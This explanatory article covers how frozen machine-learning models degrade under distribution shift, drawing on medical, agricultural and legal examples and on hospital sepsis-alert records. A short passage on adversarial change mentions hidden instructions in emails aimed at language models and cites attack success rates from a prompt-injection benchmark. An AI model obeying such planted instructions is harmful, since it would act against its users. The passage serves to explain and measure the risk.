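# How AI models age in long-lived medical, agricultural, legal and defence systems

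## What it means for a deployed model to age

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a scan, a photograph of a leaf or a typed question, into an output, such as a diagnosis, the name of a weed or a paragraph of text. Developers train the model with a program that adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large collection of past examples. Many organisations then leave the weights unchanged for as long as they use the model. Engineers call such a model "frozen", and medical-device regulators call it "locked". Hospitals, farms, law firms and armed forces may run one for years.

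A frozen model gives the same output for the same input in its fifth year as on its first day, or the same spread of outputs if it is a language model that picks its words partly at random. But patients, pests, statutes and enemy equipment change, and so do the cameras and record systems that supply the inputs. People say a model has aged when it makes more errors, or worse ones, even though the model itself is the same. How serious this is, and whether current documents or new training can fix the problem, depends on what has changed outside the model.

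### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe the data a model works on by a joint distribution, P(x, y): how often each input x occurs together with each right answer y. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each answer is. P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, which is what most predictive models are built to estimate. P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer, such as how often each set of symptoms occurs among patients who have the disease.

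Distribution shift is any difference between the P(x, y) of the training data and the P(x, y) of the data in use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that predict students' performance, distinguishes three forms by the part that changes:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same.
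- Concept drift: P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a standard example of covariate shift, a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. The table gives simple examples from four fields.

| Field | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A hospital begins to admit older patients than those in the training data | An epidemic ends and the disease becomes rarer | A new guideline lowers the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes |
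| Farming | A weed detector trained over dry soil runs over wet soil | A rainy summer makes leaf blight more common | A weed becomes resistant, so the same photograph calls for another herbicide |
| Law | Clients upload contracts in a new standard form | One type of claim takes up more of a court's caseload | A statute shortens the time limit for the same claim |
| Defence | A sensor model trained on desert footage operates over snow | Decoys make up a larger share of the objects in view | The enemy captures vehicles of a type that only friendly forces used to drive |

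Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025 is an unusually clear case of concept drift. It cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished all 696 districts. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) presents a set of test questions based on the reform. One place it covers is the commune of Ngọc Long, which was in Hà Giang province before the reform and is now in Tuyên Quang. The correct answer to the question "Which province is Ngọc Long in?" therefore changed between 30 June and 1 July, although the question stayed the same.

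Few changes involve only one kind of shift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened. One of its cases is a breast-screening model that called back three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine. The paper classes this as covariate shift because the update altered the images. But if the same pattern of pixels now corresponds to different tissue, P(y | x) has changed too. Similarly, Covid vaccination both made the disease rarer and weakened the link between infection and death.

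A model can change its own data. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a sepsis alarm that prompts early treatment changes patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order and how both relate to the outcome. They consider it an open problem to determine how much of a fall in performance each mechanism explains. Theory has been slow to address such mixtures, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is insufficient for common tasks.

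### The same test when the disease becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest of the three to show with numbers. A diagnostic model might have 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients) and 90% specificity (it raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones). If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the model raises 90 correct alarms, and 90 false ones among the 900 healthy patients, so 50% of its alarms are correct.

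Now the disease becomes rarer and only 20 patients in 1,000 are ill. The model raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones among the 980 healthy patients. Only 18 of 116 alarms are right, about 15.5%. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of patients ill, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

The model's weights, sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Neither has its overall accuracy, since it is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients both times. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would notice nothing, but its doctors would find that most alarms are now false and might start to ignore them.

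If the hospital knows the new frequency of the disease, it can correct the predicted probabilities by arithmetic, without changing the model's weights. It can work out that frequency without any confirmed diagnoses. The alarm rate has dropped from 18% to 11.6%, and with these error rates, a population in which 2% are ill would produce that rate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points to black box shift estimation, a general method of this kind.

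The calculation assumes that P(x | y) has not changed, so ill patients still produce the same kinds of inputs as before. Suppose instead that 10% of patients are still ill, but a new variant causes different symptoms and sensitivity has fallen to 26%. The model then raises 26 correct alarms and 90 false ones, again 116 in all. To tell whether the disease is receding or the model is missing 74 of every 100 ill patients, someone has to find out who was really ill, because the alarm count is the same in both cases.

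### How far old test results carry over

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classical result on what an old test can guarantee about new data. They consider a model h that answers yes or no. In the old data, inputs follow a distribution D₀ and the right answers are f₀(x); in the new data the distribution is D₁ and the right answers are f₁(x). If e₀(h) and e₁(h) are the model's error rates on old and new data, then:

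e₁(h) ≤ e₀(h) + d(D₀, D₁) + min{ E₀|f₀(x) − f₁(x)|, E₁|f₀(x) − f₁(x)| }

The error on new data is at most the sum of the error on old data, a distance d between the two input distributions, and a term for how much the right answers differ between old and new data. The distance d is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. The last term is the smaller of two averages of the difference in right answers, E₀ over the old inputs and E₁ over the new ones.

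Suppose a model erred on 5% of old cases, the distance is 0.1, and a new guideline reverses the right answer in 8% of cases. The upper bound on its error rate is then 23%. The actual rate may be far lower, and once the distance reaches 1 the bound is useless.

Estimating an input distance requires only unlabelled data, meaning inputs without their right answers. The distance d is too strict to measure from samples, so Ben-David and colleagues replace it with one that counts only the differences a given class of models could detect. They mix old and new inputs, mark each with its period, and train a classifier to tell the periods apart. If the best classifier has an error rate r, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2r), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

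The disagreement term cannot be estimated from inputs alone, because two worlds can have exactly the same inputs and opposite right answers, as the Ngọc Long question shows. In a second version of the bound, the disagreement appears as λ, the lowest combined error that any single model of the class could reach on old and new data. If a law reverses many answers, λ is large, and training on old data alone cannot be expected to yield a good model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new setting.

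Ben-David and colleagues expected the disagreement to be small in practice. That is a reasonable assumption for one of their own examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user with much the same idea of spam, but a poor one for a legal model after a reform.

Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the old data do not determine an "old right answer" for new inputs that lie outside those data, such as patients on a drug that did not exist at training time. The disagreement term can then take any value. Chen and Xia instead pair each old input with nearby new inputs and compare the answers within each pair. This measure remains well defined when the two sets of inputs do not overlap, but estimating it still requires labels from both periods.

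Labels are often slow and expensive to obtain. If a model predicts whether a patient will develop diabetes within five years, its predictions can't be fully checked until five years later. Monitoring the model's inputs is worthwhile because it can raise an alarm long before then, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the predictions are still right.

### Changes that someone chooses

Unlike shifts in weather or demography, adversarial change comes from people who choose inputs to cause mistakes. A soldier may paint a vehicle so that a recognition model misses it, or a fraudster may hide instructions to a language model in the text of an email. An ordinary error rate is an average over the inputs that happen to arrive, but an attacker looks for the worst input within reach and repeats it. A model with 1% average error may therefore fail every time against someone who has found inputs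 it gets wrong. Attackers also respond to defences, so last month's data are a weak guide to next month's.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude language models, reports that on a benchmark of hidden instructions, an attacker had an 83.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7.1% chance against its successor, Haiku 5.5. Both models were tested without the extra safeguards that the company adds to its products. The comparison shows how much protection an operator could forgo by staying with the older model, but not that Haiku 4.5 grew weaker after its release.

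### Knowledge cutoffs

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and it always comes before the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as that model's cutoff. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Amazon's cloud service launched the model on 8 September 2026 and will keep it until at least 8 September 2027, when its built-in knowledge will be more than 16 months old. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as both its "reliable knowledge cutoff" and its "training data cutoff".

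The separate entries make sense because a model's knowledge rarely ends at a single date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured which monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles each of several open models fitted best. The RedPajamas models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet they fitted the 2019 text best. Newer collections of web pages contain many old copies of the same articles, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss near-copies.

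*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events to find the dates at which their scores dropped. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cutoff in mid-2024, but its score fell from September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, nearly two years apart. For an operator, the declared cutoff is therefore best read as the latest possible date. A model's knowledge of a particular tax code or treatment guideline may end well before it.

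### How retrieval works

Retrieval is the usual remedy for a training cutoff. The operator gathers documents, splits them into passages and builds a searchable index. A search program then finds the passages that best match each question, either by shared words or by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The software gives the model these passages along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. In many newer systems, the model decides whether to search and writes the query itself.

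The weights stay the same, and only the document store needs to be current. In the notation used above, P(y | q) moved in July 2025 because the right answer to a question q about Ngọc Long changed. But if the question comes with the current official list, d, then P(y | q, d) can stay fixed while the lists change. Retrieval is thus meant to turn concept drift into covariate shift, which a frozen model is more likely to handle.

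Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage, returns the current version rather than an outdated one, and the model follows that passage over what its weights contain. The system must also run a search when one is needed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model answered from older and laxer US standards without expressing doubt, although the EU had made 15 µg/dL its limit in February 2024. The question doesn't mention a date, so a system with a search tool might not have used it.

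### Four responses to ageing

An operator can freeze the model and revalidate it by repeating the tests that justified its use on recent labelled cases. The operator can also continually train the model on new data, though it may lose abilities it had before. Adding retrieval keeps the documents current without changing the model's weights. The operator can also retire the model on a set date, whether or not anyone has seen it fail.

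Operators can combine these responses, and the right choice depends partly on the kind of shift. Adjusting the model's outputs may be enough when a disease becomes rarer, but not when a guideline changes. The choice also depends on the speed and size of the shift. Rotalinti and colleagues would use closer monitoring and a planned recalibration for a slow, small drift in a screening tool, but a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system may warrant suspending the system at once.

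Operators cannot always choose how long to keep a model. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after the announcement and 14 months after the date in the model's version name. A hospital that uses a model through such a service cannot keep using the same model after the vendor retires it. An organisation that holds the weights on its own machines can keep a model for as long as it likes, which matters most to armed forces, whose weapons platforms may serve for decades.

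## Tests of predictive models on data from later years

Researchers can measure how a model ages by training it on the early years of an archive and testing it on the later years. This temporal hold-out test takes little work, and researchers don't have to wait for the model to age, because the archive already records the outcomes of the later cases.

### How the test works

The researcher picks a date to represent the day of deployment and trains the model only on records from before it. Every other decision must also be based only on those records, including which inputs to use, how to fill in missing values and how high a risk must be to trigger an alarm. The researcher then freezes the model, runs it on the later records and scores its predictions separately for each quarter or year.

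A random split shuffles the whole archive and sets aside, for example, a fifth of the records for testing. A model that predicts the outcome for a patient from 2019 has therefore trained on other patients from 2019, 2020 and 2021. Whatever changed in those years, such as a drug, a billing code or a scanner, was already in its training data. A random split estimates how well a model performs on records from the years it was trained on, and does not measure how well it performs on later ones. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the split five times so that every record is tested once, has the same weakness.

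Models can perform much worse on data from later years than in cross-validation on earlier data. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes models that predict whether a hospital infection resists all available antibiotics. Its main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUROC was 0.924 in five-fold cross-validation on data from 2020 to 2023, but 0.586 on cases from 2024. The confidence interval for the 2024 result was 0.468 to 0.695, which includes 0.5, so the model may have predicted no better than chance.

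Only 60 cases came from 2024, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The share of resistant infections also halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%, but a change in prevalence alone (pure label shift) would not lower the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. Something else must have changed too, or the cross-validated score was too high.

A lower score in a later year is not proof of ageing either, since some years are harder to predict for any model. The remedy is to train a second model on other data from the test year and compare the two. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) applies this idea to language models. If L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the cost of the mismatch is:

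ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This excess error was smallest between neighbouring years. It was larger when old models were tested on newer text than when new models were tested on older text. This matters for the crop studies below, some of which test models on data from before their training period.

### Where the figure of 91% comes from

A much-repeated claim is that 91% of AI models degrade over time. The source is Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who reported something narrower. They chose 32 datasets from four fields:

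- next-day temperature and humidity in Basel (2 datasets)
- patients' waiting times at outpatient facilities of one hospital (4)
- departure delays at US airports (15)
- next-day closing prices of US shares (11)

On each dataset they trained four standard kinds of model: a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a gradient-boosting model (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors) and a neural network. The models got worse with age in 91% (about 116) of the 128 combinations of dataset and model type.

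None of the 128 pairs involved diagnosing patients, recognising images or writing text, and the only medical data were waiting times. Even so, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the study, along with one other, to support the claim that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years of deployment.

To measure ageing, Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before that date and tested it on data from dT days later. The result was the ratio of two mean squared errors (MSE):

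E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. Vela and colleagues used only datasets without abrupt jumps and only pairs that predicted well at the start, explaining 70–90% of the variation in the outcome. They do not state how far the ratio had to rise for a pair to count as degraded, so the 91% shows how often errors grew in these pairs but not by how much.

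Error changed over time in several ways. In some pairs it rose slowly. In others it rose sharply after a long stable period: one neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to fail, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In a third group the median error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad runs widened, so an operator who watched only the median would have missed the change. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network for weather had higher yearly peaks in error when trained on three months of data than on a full year. Some models of weather and patient traffic showed almost no ageing for several years, even though patient numbers drifted downwards.

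A frozen model's errors can't grow systematically unless the data have shifted, so Vela and colleagues can't strictly be right to conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Their experiments do support the claim that a visible trend in the data is a poor guide to which model will fail. Failure also depends on the learning method. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price higher than any it trained on, while a linear model can follow the trend upwards.

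### Ranking and calibration in medical models

A medical risk model can fail in its ranking, which statisticians call discrimination, or in its calibration. A model discriminates well if patients who go on to have the outcome tend to get higher scores than those who don't. The AUROC measures only discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. If a model starts to double everyone's predicted risk, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. But a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of cancer reaches 10% will now order many needless ones. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, conclude that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination when a model moves to a new place or period.

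The classic evidence comes from models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often occurs during a hospital stay. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but came to overstate the risk. The overstatement grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

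Much of this was label shift. Over the period the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that went on predicting 7.7% on average would have been 24% too high. The links between patients' characteristics and kidney injury also changed, and the performance of the different types of model then diverged. Machine learning did not always drift less than regression. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares the same kinds of model at predicting death within 30 days of admission, where a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest.

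EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is a more extreme case. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period the formula predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Predicted deaths rose because later patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Actual deaths fell, probably because surgery and aftercare had improved. A surgeon could still have used EuroSCORE to judge which of two patients was at greater risk, but its estimates of that risk had become much too high.

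In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to one hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. The model predicts at triage whether a patient will need admission, and the sum of its predicted probabilities forecasts how many beds will be needed. They tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

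The AUROC rose from 0.860 on the training years to an average of 0.875 on later years. Yet the average error of the bed forecast rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds a day, and reached 13.1 in one quarter. The hospital had about 208 visits a day, so an average error of 3.6 percentage points per patient is enough to put the forecast off by 7.4 beds. The worst deterioration came in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major Covid wave.

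The frozen model had aged somewhat despite its higher AUROC. A version that Williams and colleagues retrained every six months averaged 0.893 over the same period, so the later patients were easier to rank and the frozen model achieved only part of the possible gain. The retrained version also forecast beds more accurately, but it was still off by an average of 4 beds a day.

Other models still performed well on data from later years. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals. The training data ended in 2017 at one, a community hospital, and in 2018 at the other, a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. The table covers the first and last test years.

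| Hospital and condition | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, kidney injury (2018 → 2021) | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 |
| Community, delirium (2018 → 2021) | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 0.976 → 0.962 |
| Community, sepsis (2018 → 2021) | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% | 0.963 → 0.956 |
| Specialist, kidney injury (2019 → 2021) | 25.2% → 25.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% | 0.908 → 0.914 |
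| Specialist, delirium (2019 → 2021) | 3.3% → 2.9% | 20.6% → 20.5% | 0.947 → 0.936 |
| Specialist, sepsis (2019 → 2021) | 3.7% → 3.9% | 12.8% → 12.8% | 0.974 → 0.984 |

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant change in any AUROC, and the kidney models also stayed well calibrated at both hospitals. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models at the community hospital, and slightly for the sepsis models at the specialist centre. The researchers also ran a decision-curve analysis, which weighs correct alarms against false ones, and found no significant loss of usefulness in any year.

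The rate of sepsis alerts at the community hospital rose by 45% while sepsis remained equally common. Even if the model had caught every case, the share of correct alerts would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The suggested cause is that patients' records contained more observations each year, but records also grew at the specialist centre, where the alert rate stayed level. The test may also overstate the models' performance, because it scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was complete. Some of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital-software company.

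Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, used data from 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They trained a separate model on each year's intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on admissions from 2018. Because every model was tested on the same patients, a hard test year could not distort the comparison. For predicting deaths, the 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.852 and the 2017 model had 0.878, a difference of less than 0.03 between models trained on data nine years apart. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUROC, 0.881. For length of stay, the average error was 2.72 days with the oldest data and 2.62 with the newest, a difference of under two and a half hours.

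The same type of model reached 0.907 in random five-fold cross-validation on the whole archive. Ageing can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between 0.907 and 0.878, because the cross-validated models trained on about 86,000 admissions and the single-year models on roughly a tenth as many. Zhao and colleagues did not report calibration for the ten single-year models. This omission matters because APACHE IV, the older scoring system in the same intensive-care units, was known to overstate risk throughout the period.

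Temporal tests can also help developers choose a model that will last. Xiong and colleagues did this for models that predict suicide attempts from health records, using Mass General Brigham hospital data from 2005 to 2021. During that time US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, and the COVID-19 pandemic began. Their method fits a model to each past period, treats mixtures of these models as possible futures, and picks the model that does best in the worst of those futures. They report that the chosen model was more stable than the alternatives through both disruptions. The method relies on the future resembling some blend of the past, which is reasonable for a gradual change in patients but less so for a new disease.

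### Crop maps from one season to the next

Crop-mapping models use a season's satellite images to identify the crop in each field. Governments use the maps for statistics and to check subsidy claims. They typically train a model on past seasons and run it on later ones, but a crop can look different on the same date in different years. Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues report in *SwissCrop25* (2026) that, after a warm winter, Swiss fields had accumulated 53% more warmth than usual by 1 April 2024, and that winter wheat developed early.

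Most crop models are tested on fields from the same year as their training data, which is easier than testing them on a different year. Five of the 11 earlier benchmark datasets that Lauber and colleagues list cover a single season. Their own dataset covers all of Switzerland from 2019 to 2025, with 73 classes of crops and grassland. They hold out each year from 2021 to 2025 in turn and train on other years. This tests how well a model performs on a season it hasn't trained on, but it isn't quite a test of ageing, because the model tested on 2022 has also trained on later years. They found substantial shifts between seasons, and giving the models temperature data made them more robust. The best model scored 12 percentage points higher than another on a measure that counts rare crops as much as common ones.

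The evidence from the United States is more reassuring. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) trains a separate random forest on each year from 2018 to 2023 and tests each one on all six years. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, stayed between about 86% and 92% throughout. Scores were lowest on data from 2019, but the model trained on that year also did poorly on it. Testing only the 2018 model could therefore have made a year that was hard to classify look like evidence of ageing.

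*Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) reports accuracy of nearly 96% for models trained on US crop data from 2023 and then used to map crops in 2017 and 2020. *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (2025) tests models trained on 2023 data on data from 2022 at three sites. Models trained on 2022 data did better at every site, and transfer was hardest at the site where weather and crop growth had differed most between the two years. At that site, the performance of deep-learning models fell less than that of random forests.

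Both experiments, however, tested models on years before those they were trained on, whereas a model in service has to handle later years. If crops behave like the text in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, these results overstate how well a model in service would perform. The 96% figure also relies on AlphaEarth, a satellite model that Google DeepMind released in 2025 and that may have been trained on images from the test years.

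Results from Senegal were much worse. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026) compares models trained on 2018 data and tested on 2019 data with models trained and tested on 2019 data. The best method scored 8–10% lower after the one-year gap, and some others did worse than random guessing among the five crop types. Part of the loss may come from poorer labels in 2019. The researchers did not test the 2018 models on 2021 data because those data include additional crop classes. Leaving out 2021 makes sense in a study of accuracy on five crops, but a model used that year without retraining would have misclassified every field of the new classes.

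When a model is used in a new region, differences in soils, slopes and planting habits can make it less accurate, which can easily be mistaken for ageing. *TRNet* (2026), a study of rice mapping, partly separates the two effects. Its models were trained on images from July 2023 and tested on images from August 2024, both in an area where the test plots stayed the same and in a second area that was also new to the models. Every method did worse in both areas, and the loss was somewhat larger in the second. Even in the first area, the month changed along with the year, and rice looks different in August than in July, so the loss there can't be attributed to one year's ageing alone.

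All these crop studies used archived images, and none followed a system that farmers or agencies had in service for several years. Their results are also weak evidence about other farm models. Maize looks much the same from one year to the next once the weather is taken into account, but a disease detector may have to identify a pest absent from its training data, and a yield model may have to make predictions during a drought worse than any on record.

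### What an archive leaves out

A temporal hold-out test estimates how much a model would have aged if nobody had intervened or acted on its predictions. In a working hospital, people act on the predictions, which changes the model's data. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model whose warnings lead to successful treatment will then appear to have overstated the risk.

Archived records are also more complete than live data. They may include a laboratory result that arrived hours after a working model would have needed it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, compared four hospital systems before and after deployment, using only the inputs available at the time of each prediction. Poor performance was more strongly associated with late and missing inputs than with changes in the patient population. A test on completed records would not detect this problem.

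The design doesn't measure harm either. A forecast that is wrong by seven beds may leave patients waiting in corridors, or an experienced manager may correct it by hand. When alerts from a sepsis model more than doubled in 2020, one hospital switched the model off, a decision nobody could have predicted from the model's AUROC.

Finally, an archive can't contain attackers' responses to a model that did not yet exist. Old malware samples, for example, show only how malware authors responded to earlier detectors.

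## Records of hospital systems in use

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Many US hospitals run software that scores inpatients' risk of sepsis and sends an alert when the score is high. One of these products, the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, is the best-known example of an AI model that was switched off because the hospital's patients had changed.

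### A sepsis alert in the first weeks of Covid

The University of Michigan's hospital stopped its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses had reported too many of them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is a case of concept drift, since a high temperature no longer pointed to a bacterial infection as strongly as before. The account is first-hand, as one co-author chaired the committee that switched the model off, but it gives no accuracy figures.

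Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the same model in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first Covid case, 9% of patients triggered an alert on an average day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). The number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled because there were also fewer patients.

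The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would only have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients with high scores or from higher scores among the usual ones.

The extra alerts were not necessarily wrong. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with Covid in the first wave went on to intensive care or died, so many did need urgent attention. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis. The count is good evidence that the alerts became a much heavier burden within weeks. The claim that they also became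 less accurate rests on the judgement of Michigan's staff.

### Ageing or a poor fit from the start

The sepsis model had performed badly before the pandemic too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* dates those stays to 2018 and 2019. If the hospital had first measured accuracy in April 2020, it could easily have blamed Covid for errors the model had been making for years.

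People often use "drift" for both problems. Interviewees in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported drift, but one described a model that worked well for one group of patients and failed for others, which can happen on the first day of use.

Records of live hospital systems rarely include all three scores needed to show that a model has aged. These are the model's score at installation, a later score measured in the same way at the same hospital, and a freshly trained model's score on the later patients.

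Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built a model to find radiology reports that recommend a follow-up scan. Murphy, in *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance*, reports that the model's accuracy had started to decline. *Machine Learning Model Drift* (2022) describes the researchers' response. The original model had trained on 1,000 reports from 2016. The researchers labelled 1,385 reports from 2019 and 2020, used 900 of them for new training and kept 485 for testing.

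| Model, tested on 2019–2020 reports | Share of recommendations found | Share of flagged reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Original model from 2016 | 66% | 86% |
| Original model, retrained with newer reports | 54% | 83% |
| New random forest, trained on old and newer reports | 80% | 90% |

The new random forest found significantly more recommendations than the original model. But it used a different learning method as well as different data, and giving the original model newer reports did not help, so ageing may not explain the whole gap. The test was also small. Only about 55 of the 485 reports (11%) contained a recommendation, so the difference between 66% and 80% is about eight reports.

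Other systems have shown no clear decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a Covid diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 (range 0.66 to 0.74) for 19 weeks after deployment. That is a short period, although Covid was changing quickly.

### How a hospital monitors a model

Monitoring usually begins with the inputs. The hospital picks a reference period, such as the first three months of use, and compares it with recent data on patients' ages, how often each test is ordered and how many values are missing. Finlayson and colleagues list changes that such checks should look for. An update to the record system may alter the definition of a variable. A more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, changes what a detectable level means. After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for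 tests.

The hospital can also compare the model's outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. This is often more informative than comparing each input separately, because a change in an input the model hardly uses barely affects its output.

Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can check the predictions against them. It should check calibration as well as ranking, because the kidney-injury models at the veterans' hospitals failed on calibration.

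All these figures vary from day to day, so the hospital needs a rule for telling a real change from chance. A control chart provides one. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. *Standardization of case definition and development of early-warning model*, a study of respiratory infections, gives the formula:

C_t = max{0, C_(t−1) + X_t − (μ + kσ)}, with an alarm when C_t ≥ hσ

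X_t is the figure for day t, μ is its normal average and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much it normally varies. The allowance kσ keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up in the sum. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a run of low days can't offset a later rise.

Suppose a model screens 100 patients a day and normally flags 10. Chance alone gives the daily number a standard deviation of 3 (the square root of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9). With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the chart adds up each day's excess over 11.5 and raises an alarm when the sum reaches 12. From day 4, the average number flagged rises to 14.5 a day.

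| Day | Patients flagged | Difference from 11.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 16 | +4.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | +1.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 15 | +3.5 | 12 (alarm) |

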